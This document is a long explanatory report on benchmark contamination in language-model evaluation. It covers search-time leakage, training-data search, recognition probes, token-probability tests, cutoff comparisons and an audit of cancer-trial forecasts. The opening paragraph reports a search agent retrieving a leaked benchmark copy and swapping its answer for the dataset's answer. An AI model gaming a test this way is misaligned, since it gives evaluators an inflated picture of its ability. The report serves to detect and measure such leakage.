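When a benchmark leaks through a search tool, researchers call it search-time contamination. Han and colleagues ran three search agents from the company Perplexity in mid-2025 and checked which web addresses the agents retrieved. The agents reached copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions overall. The rate was roughly 3.4% for HLE, between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, and about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the log for one HLE question, an agent replaces its wrong answer with the one in the dataset.

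Perplexity's most thorough agent was about 20 points more accurate on the HLE questions for which it found a copy. These were 3.4% of the questions, so the gain adds about 0.7 points to the total score. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions dropped by around 15%, so the gain was not just because these questions were easier. On GPQA, finding copies did not clearly improve overall accuracy, because the agents could answer most of the questions without the web.

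This method looked only for the benchmark's name in Hugging Face addresses, so it missed copies on other sites and could count pages that did not show the answer. Wang and colleagues distinguished between search results that merely list a benchmark-related page, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only pages with both consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the agent's provisional answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% afterwards. Part of this rise comes from the researchers counting missing provisional answers as wrong.

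Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination raised scores by up to 4%. This figure comes from 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where no benchmark-related page appeared in its search results. But it found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most two points of the four-point difference. The rest may be because the questions where such pages did appear were easier.

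Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without it (97%).

Restricting an agent to scholarly sources does not solve the leakage problem. An agent called Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Anyone who builds a test from an archive has to block the agent's access to the later part of that archive.

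### Inflated scores and stable rankings

If contamination helps all models about equally, it matters less to someone who only wants to know which model is best. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved by more than three places.

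The method also detected a known leak. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after an adjustment for changes in difficulty. One of these models fell 17 places in a ranking on school mathematics problems when the wording changed. In a simulation, the order of the models changed little until a leak gave half of them an advantage of about 16 points. Among the public models, 95% of the measured advantages were 3.5 points or less.

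The comparison can miss training on reworded test items, because that training also raises scores on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore repeated it with newly written questions, and the correlation was still 0.972. They tested models from the Llama 3 period and earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Even if it does, a stable ranking does not show how far each score is inflated, so it does not show whether any of the models inferred its answers.

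### What a benchmark report should disclose

A benchmark report should give readers enough information to estimate how much of a score each kind of leak could explain. It should list the source of the questions, when each question and each answer first became public, and any open copies the testers know about. It should also give the model's exact version, release date and training cutoff. If the developer claims to have "decontaminated" the training data, the report should specify whether the filter matched words or meaning and how many duplicates it found, because the claim alone gives readers little information.

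If the model could search, readers need the list of blocked sites, any date limits and the method for detecting leaked answers. Han and colleagues recommend also publishing the results after applying such measures and, where possible, full records of the agents' searches. The most informative set of scores would cover the model without search, with unrestricted search, and with search but the leaks blocked. Full records contain the questions and can become another leaked copy, so testers can limit access to them until they retire the benchmark.

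Evaluations should report the headline score alongside scores on reworded or newly written questions, with a confidence interval for each. Spiesberger and colleagues also advise reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance, to show whether an improvement extends beyond one test. When answers come from published papers, evaluations should also report the share each model can guess without doing the work, as the ReplicationBench figures for o4-mini illustrate.

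The report should also name the grader and give the sampling temperature. Before grading any model, testers should run the reference solutions through their grading software. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a widely used evaluation program, it marked only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions as correct, and they worked with its developers to fix the error.

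## Checking whether a model already knows a test item

A leaked benchmark affects some models more than others. To check a particular model, a tester can search its training data, ask it about the test items or measure how well it predicts their text. The table lists these checks from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What the tester needs | Cost | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
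| Search of the training data | The full training corpus | Seconds per query with an existing index; terabytes of disk to build one | The text was in the data |
| Recognition probe | Only the model's answers | One prompt per item, plus grading | The model learned something about this item |
| Token-probability test | The probability of every token in the item | One or two passes through the model per item | The text resembles the training data, which may or may not include the item |

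### Searching the training data

A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI (which makes the OLMo models), publish all their training data. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first.

*Infini-gram* (2024) uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end of the corpus, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in sorted order. Every occurrence of a phrase therefore falls in one block of the list, just as words beginning with "astro" are together in a dictionary. A program finds the block by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. The length of the block is the number of times the phrase occurs. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a corpus of that size, but it can stay on disk, and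 searches don't need a GPU.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the storage to less than half the size of the text itself with a compressed index that biologists use to search DNA. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly web pages, in 50 days on one machine and put the search tool online. To look for contamination, they split each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculated the share that occur anywhere in the corpus. They called an item clean if the share was below 20%, "dirty" if it was 80% or more, and suspicious if it was in between.

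By this method, up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was contaminated. But for benchmarks of this type, the search covered only the passages, which in SQuAD come from Wikipedia, and not the questions. A match therefore shows only that a crawl included the Wikipedia article. Testers who use an archive face the same problem, because a match on a paper's introduction does not show that the paper's result was in the data. They should search for the sentence that states the result.

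A tester can also start from the model's answer. The *OLMoTrace* tool (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. For OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

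Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. For example, when OLMo 2 solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one line of its working in the post-training data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. That line could appear in solutions to many different problems.

A failed exact search does not rule out a paraphrase. If an abstract reports "a hazard ratio of 0.70" and a news story reports "a 30% lower risk", a search for the first phrase will miss the second. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness in programs with renamed variables. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on excerpts of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method in how high it ranked the true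 source. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. A change of notation or units could interrupt matches for a scientific result in the same way.

Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, finds some of these paraphrases, but it also returns many false matches. For ZebraLogic, most close matches that weren't copies were much simpler puzzles. A search like theirs, of a small sample of the pretraining data, can also easily miss a single press release.

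Exact search can also show where a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus for statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. These documents repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next, so the researchers searched only for 14-word spans that no earlier document contained. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The last match was a statement from 2 November 2022, although the developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. A tester could run the same search on papers from each month of an archive. The result is still approximate, since a news article quoting a statement also produces a match.

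### Asking for something the model could not guess

If the training data are private, the tester has to question the model to find out whether it has seen a test item. A recognition probe works only if a model that has never seen the item would almost certainly fail the probe.

Questions with two possible answers are poor tests of memory. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date on which the Federal Reserve had changed its interest rate and asked whether the rate went up or down. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. One model, trained only on text from before 2012, scored 0.65 on later decisions that it could not have known. The researchers could not explain this score, but a model can do better than chance if its general expectations happen to fit the period. Modern models scored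 between 0.64 and 0.95, so a score of 0.7 would be weak evidence that a model remembered the decisions.

A better probe is to ask the model for an arbitrary detail, such as an exact sample size or a trial's registration number. Fezzi's audit of cancer forecasts uses the registration number. Two recent benchmarks of research ideas instead test whether models can reconstruct whole papers.

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a recent deep-learning paper. To exclude papers the models already knew, they gave each model only the title and asked for the paper's problem, method and findings. They removed any text after a colon in the title, because subtitles often describe the method. Another language model scored the answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with a summary of the real paper.

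The researchers first tried the probe on Claude Opus 5 with 849 popular papers from May 2023 to August 2026. The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. This drop near the model's cutoff is good evidence that the probe detects memory. They then excluded every paper on which any audited model scored 80 or more, which left 87 in the test set.

The threshold of 80 catches only obvious recall. A model could score 70 because it remembered most of a paper, and the paper would stay in the test. On the 87 papers, average scores ranged from 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra to 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher averages may come from plausible guesses from the title, and Astra may have declined to guess, so the same score can mean different things for different models. The published scores also cover Claude Fable 5, but the main experiment tested Fable 5.1.

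In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to recite the background section and reference list of each target paper. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "the drug reduced admissions in older patients" and "the drug lowered admissions in patients" share five words in order. The usual formula doubles that number and divides it by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 10/13, or 0.77.

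The average score was 0.014 for backgrounds and 0.060 for reference lists. For backgrounds, the paper reports that "91% of models self-report the paper as unknown", which probably means 91% of answers. The figure for reference lists was 79%. One old model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, made up references and still scored up to 0.17, so a small overlap is not evidence of memory.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the probe tests for near-verbatim recall, and a model can know what a paper found without being able to recite its introduction. Mo and colleagues also give no scores for older papers that the models had certainly read, so it is unclear whether the probe would have detected exposure. *Priced Guidance* is more convincing on this point, since its probe gave high scores for material from before the cutoff.

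Mo and colleagues also report that models able to reproduce more of the papers did slightly worse on the benchmark, but with only 21 models, the correlation of −0.32 could easily be due to chance. Their strongest evidence against memorization is that nearly all the models' training cutoffs came before the papers were published.

A recognition probe needs two control groups: items from well before the training cutoff, which the model has probably seen, and items published after the model's release. The first group shows how often the probe detects memory, and the second shows how often the model passes by guessing.

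### Tests on token probabilities

Statistical tests use the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, without requiring the model to answer anything. Wen and colleagues note that these probabilities are unavailable for many leading closed models, so the tests mostly suit models that a tester can download.

The best-known test, Min-K%, assumes that a text from the training data contains few tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability. It averages the lowest *k*% of the tokens' log probabilities. For example, if each of the ten words in "Astronomers measured a mass of 4.7 Earths for the planet" is one token and *k* is 20, the test averages only the two lowest values.

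- A model that has not read the sentence gives "4.7" a probability of 0.01 and "Astronomers" 0.05, and every other word a higher one. The natural logarithms are −4.61 and −3.00, and the score is −3.80.
- A model that has read it gives "4.7" a probability of 0.40. The two least likely words are now "Astronomers" at 0.06 and "measured" at 0.12, and the score is −2.47.

A higher score suggests that the text was in the model's training data. But a sentence with no unusual words also scores high, and no fixed value separates texts in the training data from other texts, so the tester has to set a threshold using comparison texts.

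Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a test called CoDeC that avoids this problem by comparing each text with itself. It first records the average log-probability of the item's tokens. It then places another item from the same dataset before the first one and measures again. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra example usually helps, because it shows the model the format and style. With a familiar one, it adds little and can disrupt memorized sequences. The CoDeC score is the share of items that become less probable:

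CoDeC score = (number of items with a lower average log-probability after the added example) / (number of items).

The score is the percentage of abstracts that become less probable. About 100 abstracts give a stable score, and each needs two passes through the model. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%.

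In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. A third method, which adjusts for how far ordinary software can compress the text, reached 89.6%. BrainBench's developers also used this third method to check for memorization.

These figures are for whole datasets, and CoDeC cannot show which items a model was trained on. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on the MMLU questions they had left out. In OLMo 7B, the scores of the training datasets rose sharply within the first 10,000 of 477,000 training steps, when the model had probably not yet been trained on most of the items. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text. This makes it a poor check for a temporal holdout from arXiv, because a model trained on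 many older abstracts might also get a high score on new ones.

### When the test detects the date

Membership tests check whether a text was in a model's training data. To validate one, researchers need texts that the model has seen and texts that it has not. They can use papers published after the model's training cutoff as the unseen texts, but these also differ from earlier papers in vocabulary, topics and style. A preprint from 2026 may name instruments and software that did not exist in 2023, and a model with a 2023 cutoff will give those names low probabilities. The test will then separate the later papers from the earlier ones even if none of them were in the training data.

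The Federal Reserve documents show how large this effect can be. Arunkumar and colleagues knew which documents had distinctive text in OLMo 2's corpus, so they could check Min-K% directly. Across all the documents, it did moderately well at separating those they had found from those they had not (AUC 0.77). But the corpus contained 97% of the committee's short statements up to 2022 and only 38% of its longer minutes, and Min-K% also distinguishes statements from minutes (AUC 0.83). When the researchers compared only documents of the same type and year, the AUC fell to 0.54, which is not clearly different from chance.

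The error can also go the other way. The same team tested four small models, each trained only on text from before a known date. A working test should give documents from before that date higher familiarity scores than later ones. The simplest score, average log-probability, was usually lower for the earlier documents, with AUCs from 0.16 to 0.49, because the Federal Reserve's language had changed over the decades.

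Arunkumar and colleagues also cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, a 2024 study by Michael Duan and colleagues. It found that membership tests barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, and that earlier successes came from comparing texts from different periods.

The same effect may have raised CoDeC's AUC of 99.9%, because its unseen datasets all appeared after the models' cutoffs. Many also differed in kind from the training sets, as school mathematics problems do from arXiv papers. The team also trained four models further on ten datasets, one at a time, and each time the score rose above 90%. This experiment does not have the same weakness, because the text was identical before and after, so the change must have come from the training. It shows that CoDeC responds to heavy, recent exposure, but CoDeC may not detect a single copy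 seen early in pretraining.

A tester who uses a membership test on an archive should compare papers of the same type from the same months. This is difficult without a searchable corpus, because the tester doesn't know which of those papers the model was trained on.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A cheap alternative is to leave the remembered items in the test and instruct the model to answer as if it were, say, January 2023. The evidence is against this. Arunkumar and colleagues summarize three studies:

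- Zehan Li, Yuxuan Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that telling models to ignore what they knew left a 52% gap between pretended and true ignorance on forecasting questions.
- Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models still recalled economic data after being told to respect a historical boundary.
- Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models false dates before asking for economic forecasts. No modern model passed the first of their tests.

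Telling a model to ignore an outcome leaves the outcome in its parameters, where it can still make the correct answer more probable. The model also has no record of when it learned each fact. In the invented heart-failure trial from the start, a model that has read the result could avoid mentioning it, as instructed, and still predict success with a sensible argument about the drug class. A reader could not tell this answer from a real forecast. Asking a model to reason only from the evidence in the prompt has the same weakness.

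### What a negative result leaves open

A positive result on a good recognition probe proves exposure. For example, if a model without web search gives the registration number of an obscure trial, it must have learned the number in training. The tester still has to ask about the outcome separately, because registries publish these numbers long before the results.

A negative result does not prove that the model has no memory of the item. The model may need a different cue, such as the first sentence of the abstract instead of the title. Its post-training may have taught it to decline when it is unsure. It may also remember none of the details the probe tests but still remember that the drug worked, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no forecasting question.

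Removing the items that a model recognizes therefore reduces the effect of memory but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example, a model remembers 30 of 100 items, answers 95% of those correctly and has a true ability of 40%, so it scores 56.5% on the full test. If a probe detects 18 of the 30 remembered items and the tester removes them, 82 items remain, of which the model still remembers 12. Its expected score is now 48%, so only about half of the overstatement is gone. The tester would not see the other half, since every remaining item has passed the check.

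## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Testers cannot find every item a model remembers, so many researchers compare groups of items instead. They score the model on items from before and after its training cutoff, and they treat a drop on the later items as evidence of contamination. They reason that the model could have memorized only the earlier items, so any advantage on those must come from memory.

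The comparison seems to work on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labelled with the dates of the contests they came from. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, analysed its published scores, comparing each model with models that had much later cutoffs to allow for changes in difficulty. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 points at its cutoff of October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its cutoff of April 2024. Neither model showed a statistically significant drop at any other date they tried. But the drop often does not appear with questions from scientific papers.

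### Questions generated from arXiv papers

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) asks models questions based on theorems that each have a single exact answer, and gives them the text of the source paper up to the theorem. It compared three models on papers from 2022, before the models' training cutoffs, and on papers from around the start of 2025, after them. All three did better on the newer papers. The researchers doubted that mathematics had become easier, and suggested that the training data included a lot of mathematics from shortly before the cutoff, which made the models more familiar with current topics.

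*Test of Time* repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues (a different team) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 through June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini generated questions that had one definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. After filtering and manual checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the months. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered them without web search.

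Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). In physics, all eight models scored higher. In mathematics, six scored higher, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower. There were only about 33 mathematics questions a month, so chance could explain either drop.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats eight models in two subjects as 16 independent observations, but all the models answered the same questions, so easier questions in 2025 would have raised all their scores. The result is good evidence against a large general drop, but weaker evidence of a rise.

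The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding five important terms in the abstract of each paper, using the RealMath papers and their own set of 400. Another language model graded the answers.

| Source of abstracts | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath papers | GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| RealMath papers | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
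| RealMath papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |
| *Test of Time* papers | o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| *Test of Time* papers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| *Test of Time* papers | Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

On the RealMath papers, the three models that had done better on newer theorems did worse on newer abstracts, so the form of the question changed the direction of the result. It is less certain that memory caused the drop, because the two groups of papers are more than two years apart and newer terms may be harder to fill in even for a model that has memorized nothing. On the team's own papers, the drops are too small to mean much, because with 2,000 blanks chance alone typically changes the difference by two points or more.

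### What rewording does to the drop

If scores drop after the training cutoff because a model remembers the exact wording of older items, rewording the items should remove the drop. *Test of Time* used o4-mini to change the story, names and test values in 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the algorithm that solves each one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems but not on the reworded ones.

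Rewording worked less well on multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop after its cutoff shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. But GPT-4o-mini still dropped 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 on the original wording. The team reworded the questions but not the answer options, so a model that remembered the event could still pick the right answer.

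The team also used influence functions to look for traces of the source papers in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. These functions estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. The team chose 40 arXiv papers from the model's public training data, wrote one question of each type for every paper, and ranked 10,000 training documents by their influence on each answer.

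For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper had the most influence in 31 of 40 cases and was among the top three in all 40. For generated questions, it had the most influence in only 7 cases and was among the top three in 10. The sample is small. Fill-in-the-blank questions also repeat most of the abstract, so some of the influence may reflect shared wording. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the results for generated questions show that a paper in the training data can have little influence on a model's answer to a question about one of the paper's theorems.

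Scores on generated questions that stay flat across the training cutoff have two possible explanations. Training on the earlier papers may not have helped the models, in which case the score is a fair measure of ability. Or it may have helped, but the newer questions were easier by about the same amount.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle it

Suppose a model scores 45% on items from before its cutoff and 40% on later ones. At least three explanations fit:

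| True ability on earlier items | Added by memory | True ability on later items | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 points | 40% | The model's knowledge is out of date for the later items |
| 40% | 5 points | 40% | Ability is constant and memory causes the whole drop |
| 35% | 10 points | 40% | The earlier items were harder, which hides half the effect of memory |

Zhang and Stadie proved that this problem is general. Without other information about a model's ability on the earlier items, memory could account for anywhere from none to all of its score on them. Adding items makes the score more precise but does not narrow that range.

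They also showed that models can fail the usual check without having memorized anything. They took five leading models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and kept only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They then compared the earlier half with the later half using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower is better. Relative to human crowd forecasts, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. For scale, raising a forecast from 50% to 56% for an event that then happens lowers the Brier score by 0.056.

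If the documented cutoffs are correct, none of these models could have remembered an outcome. Their scores probably fell because a model knows most about the period just before its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. Scores can therefore drop after the cutoff without contamination, and a flat curve does not rule contamination out.

### What else differs between the two groups

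Items from before and after the cutoff can differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's forecasts of research topics in periods it might have seen with its forecasts for later periods. The success rates were 74.4% and 72.8%, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to 8.5 points. They declined to call their benchmark free of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty. *Test of Time* suggests that a growing number of trivial papers on arXiv might explain why its models improved. Separately, new items can closely resemble old ones, and selecting items by date does not prevent this.

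Training data often contains little about the months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about a finding for years. *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on 1,713 questions about news events, found two drops in Claude Sonnet 4's scores. The average score, out of 2, was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The model's declared cutoff was January 2025. Part of the first drop came from the model refusing to answer more often, so the scores may understate what it learned about 2023 and 2024.

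*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs of incomplete coverage. The researchers trained six models on web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs, and five also got better at questions about events from before the cutoff. The researchers attributed this mainly to old pages in the new crawls, since 60–70% of the addresses had appeared in earlier crawls. Some of the gain may instead come from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

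Uncertain cutoffs put items in the wrong group. If memory adds *L* points on the items a model has seen, and the model has seen a share *s*₁ of the earlier items and *s*₂ of the later ones, the expected drop is

drop = *L*(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

With *L* = 10, *s*₁ = 0.7 and *s*₂ = 0.1, memory produces a drop of only 6 points. Paleka and colleagues note that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. If a model's token probabilities are public but its training data are not, a tester can look for the cutoff of a particular source. *Dated Data* did this by measuring how well models predicted *New York Times* articles from each month. The predictions became worse for articles from early 2020, when the web crawls in the models' training data ended.

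A tester can also leave out items from the months around the cutoff, and count an item as "after" only if its outcome came after the model's release. This puts fewer items in the wrong group, but it also moves the groups further apart in time, so they are more likely to differ in difficulty.

Finally, the model behind a name can change. Anthropic says that a general name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" moves to the newest version, usually within a week of its release, while a name that includes a date always refers to the same version. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's service supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google gives that model a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that its knowledge of some subjects may stop in January 2025. To avoid using the wrong model's cutoff in the analysis, a tester should request a dated version where one exists and save the version name that the service returns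 with each answer.

### Looking for a sudden drop

Difficulty and general knowledge usually change gradually, while a model's memory of outcomes should end at the cutoff. A tester can therefore look for a sudden drop in scores within a few months of that date, as in the LiveCodeBench analysis, and check that no similar drop appears at other dates.

Zhang and Stadie tested this method by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The score dropped by 0.052 around an artificial cutoff in the copy trained with the outcomes, and by only 0.012 in the copy trained without them.

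The method detected the leak but exaggerated its size. The planted outcomes had improved the earlier forecasts by only 0.024 on average. Most of them (83%) were "no", so the first copy leaned towards "no" on later questions too, which made its later forecasts worse and the drop larger. A sudden drop can therefore be good evidence of a leak even if its size is not the right amount to subtract from the score. Thin coverage before the cutoff makes the drop smaller.

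### Comparing two models

A second model with an earlier cutoff can show how much the difficulty changed. If model A has the later cutoff and model B the earlier one, the estimate is

effect of memory = (A − B on items only A could have seen) − (A − B on items neither could have seen).

In this invented example, A's training data end in June 2026 and B's in December 2025:

| Date of outcome | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
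|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | 47% | 37% | 10 points |
| July to November 2026 | 44% | 39% | 5 points |

The estimated effect of memory is 10 − 5 = 5 points. A's score fell by only 3 points because the later items were easier, as B's 2-point rise shows. Fezzi used this comparison on forecasts of cancer trials.

The formula assumes that A's lead would have stayed the same if A had remembered nothing. This may be wrong, because A also has more recent knowledge of the field, covering the first half of 2026. That could increase its lead in those months even if its training data included none of the outcomes.

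The comparison also needs a model whose training cutoff is earlier than the benchmark's release. In one set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found no such model for 9 of the benchmarks. They obtained a stable estimate only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, so that the models with cutoffs before and after its release were of similar ability.

### Adding a control that cannot remember

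The second forecaster, or control, can be anything that could not have learned the outcomes, such as a much older model, a simple statistical model or a set of forecasts recorded before the events. The tester subtracts the control's change in score from that of the model under test.

The control has to respond to time in the same way as the model. When Zhang and Stadie tested a recent Qwen model with GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant effect of memory. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate rose to 0.055. A weak model has little recent knowledge to lose, so its score barely changes, and the stronger model's normal decline then looks like memory. A statistical model can also fail as a control because, as Fezzi found, one of its inputs may leak the outcome, and the strength of that leak can change over time.

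Forecasts recorded before the outcomes existed are the safest control against memory. ForecastBench keeps such forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is fairly strong evidence of a leak, although only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. With two other models as controls, the drop was 0.034 and not significant.

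Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop for three other leading models at their own cutoffs. But the smallest effects their comparisons could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks remain possible.

### How many items the comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for planning such tests. For two separate groups of items, with expected accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is

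*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real drop of the expected size four times out of five. For a drop from 40% to 35%, the calculation is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470.

A tester therefore needs roughly 1,500 items on each side of the cutoff. The number rises steeply for smaller drops:

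| Drop from 40% accuracy | Items needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 80 |
| 10 points | about 350 |
| 5 points | about 1,470 |
| 2 points | about 9,300 |

Few archives can supply that many new items quickly. RealMath estimates that its method could produce a little over 70 questions a month, so 1,470 would take almost two years. Five months would give about 350. A test with 350 questions from after the cutoff could reliably detect only drops of about 7 points or more, even with an unlimited number of questions from before it.

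Comparing two models takes a similar number of items. If both score around 40% and their results on individual items have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,500 items in each period. Fezzi had at most 93 trials in one period and 43 in the other. A test of that size, if scored by accuracy, could reliably detect only effects of about 25 points or more.

Several questions from the same paper provide less evidence about a model than the same number from different papers, because a model that understands the paper tends to get them all right. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage. To restore the original precision, a tester would need about nine times as many questions. Taking one question from each of 1,500 papers is therefore better than taking five from each of 300.

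Asking the model each question several times and averaging the results also helps. In an example where the difficulty of the questions varies widely, Miller calculates that four answers per question halve the variance, as would doubling the number of questions. Further answers help less and less, because they reduce the randomness in the model's responses but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

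## A worked audit of forecasts of cancer trials

Fezzi's audit applied input checks, recognition probes and date comparisons to a single dataset, so it can illustrate the whole procedure. In October 2026, four language models forecast whether Phase 3 cancer trials would finish or stop early. Phase 3 trials are usually large and follow early evidence that a treatment works.

The data came from ClinicalTrials.gov records of 2,366 trials with posted results. Fezzi used the 1,691 that began by 2015 to train a gradient-boosted tree, a statistical model that combines many small decision trees and is not trained on the literature. The other 675 trials formed the test set, of which 509 were completed and 166 stopped early.

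Each prompt described the disease, treatments, main outcome measures, enrolment, sponsor type, trial groups and eligibility rules, but left out the title and registry number. Each model replied with the probability that the trial would be completed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUC of 0.923, GPT-5.5 0.874, Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.868 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.767, compared with 0.716 for the tree. Taken at face value, Claude's score means that it would rank a random completed trial above a random stopped one 92% of the time.

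### Step one: compare the inputs with their earlier versions

The enrolment figure in a trial's registry record is not always part of the trial's design. *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, the registry's guide for sponsors, defines the field as either the target or the actual number of participants. For trials that began on or after 18 January 2017, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires sponsors to enter the actual number once they have finished collecting data on the main outcome. If a sponsor plans to enrol 600 patients but stops after 280, the record first shows 600 and later 280.

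The same regulations require the registry to keep earlier versions public, which makes the leak measurable. Fezzi downloaded every version of every record and tested how well different numbers ranked the trials:

| Forecast based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment | 0.755 |
| Tree with all current fields | 0.716 |
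| Tree without enrolment | 0.556 |

The median ratio of actual to planned enrolment was 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. This ratio therefore worked better as a predictor than the trained tree, which was given actual enrolment but not planned enrolment. Without actual enrolment, the tree lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051, so they had some other source of information.

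Fezzi also gave the models each record as the sponsor first registered it. With enrolment left out, the models' AUCs on these original records differed by at most 0.014 from those on the current records, so later edits to the other fields seem to have revealed little.

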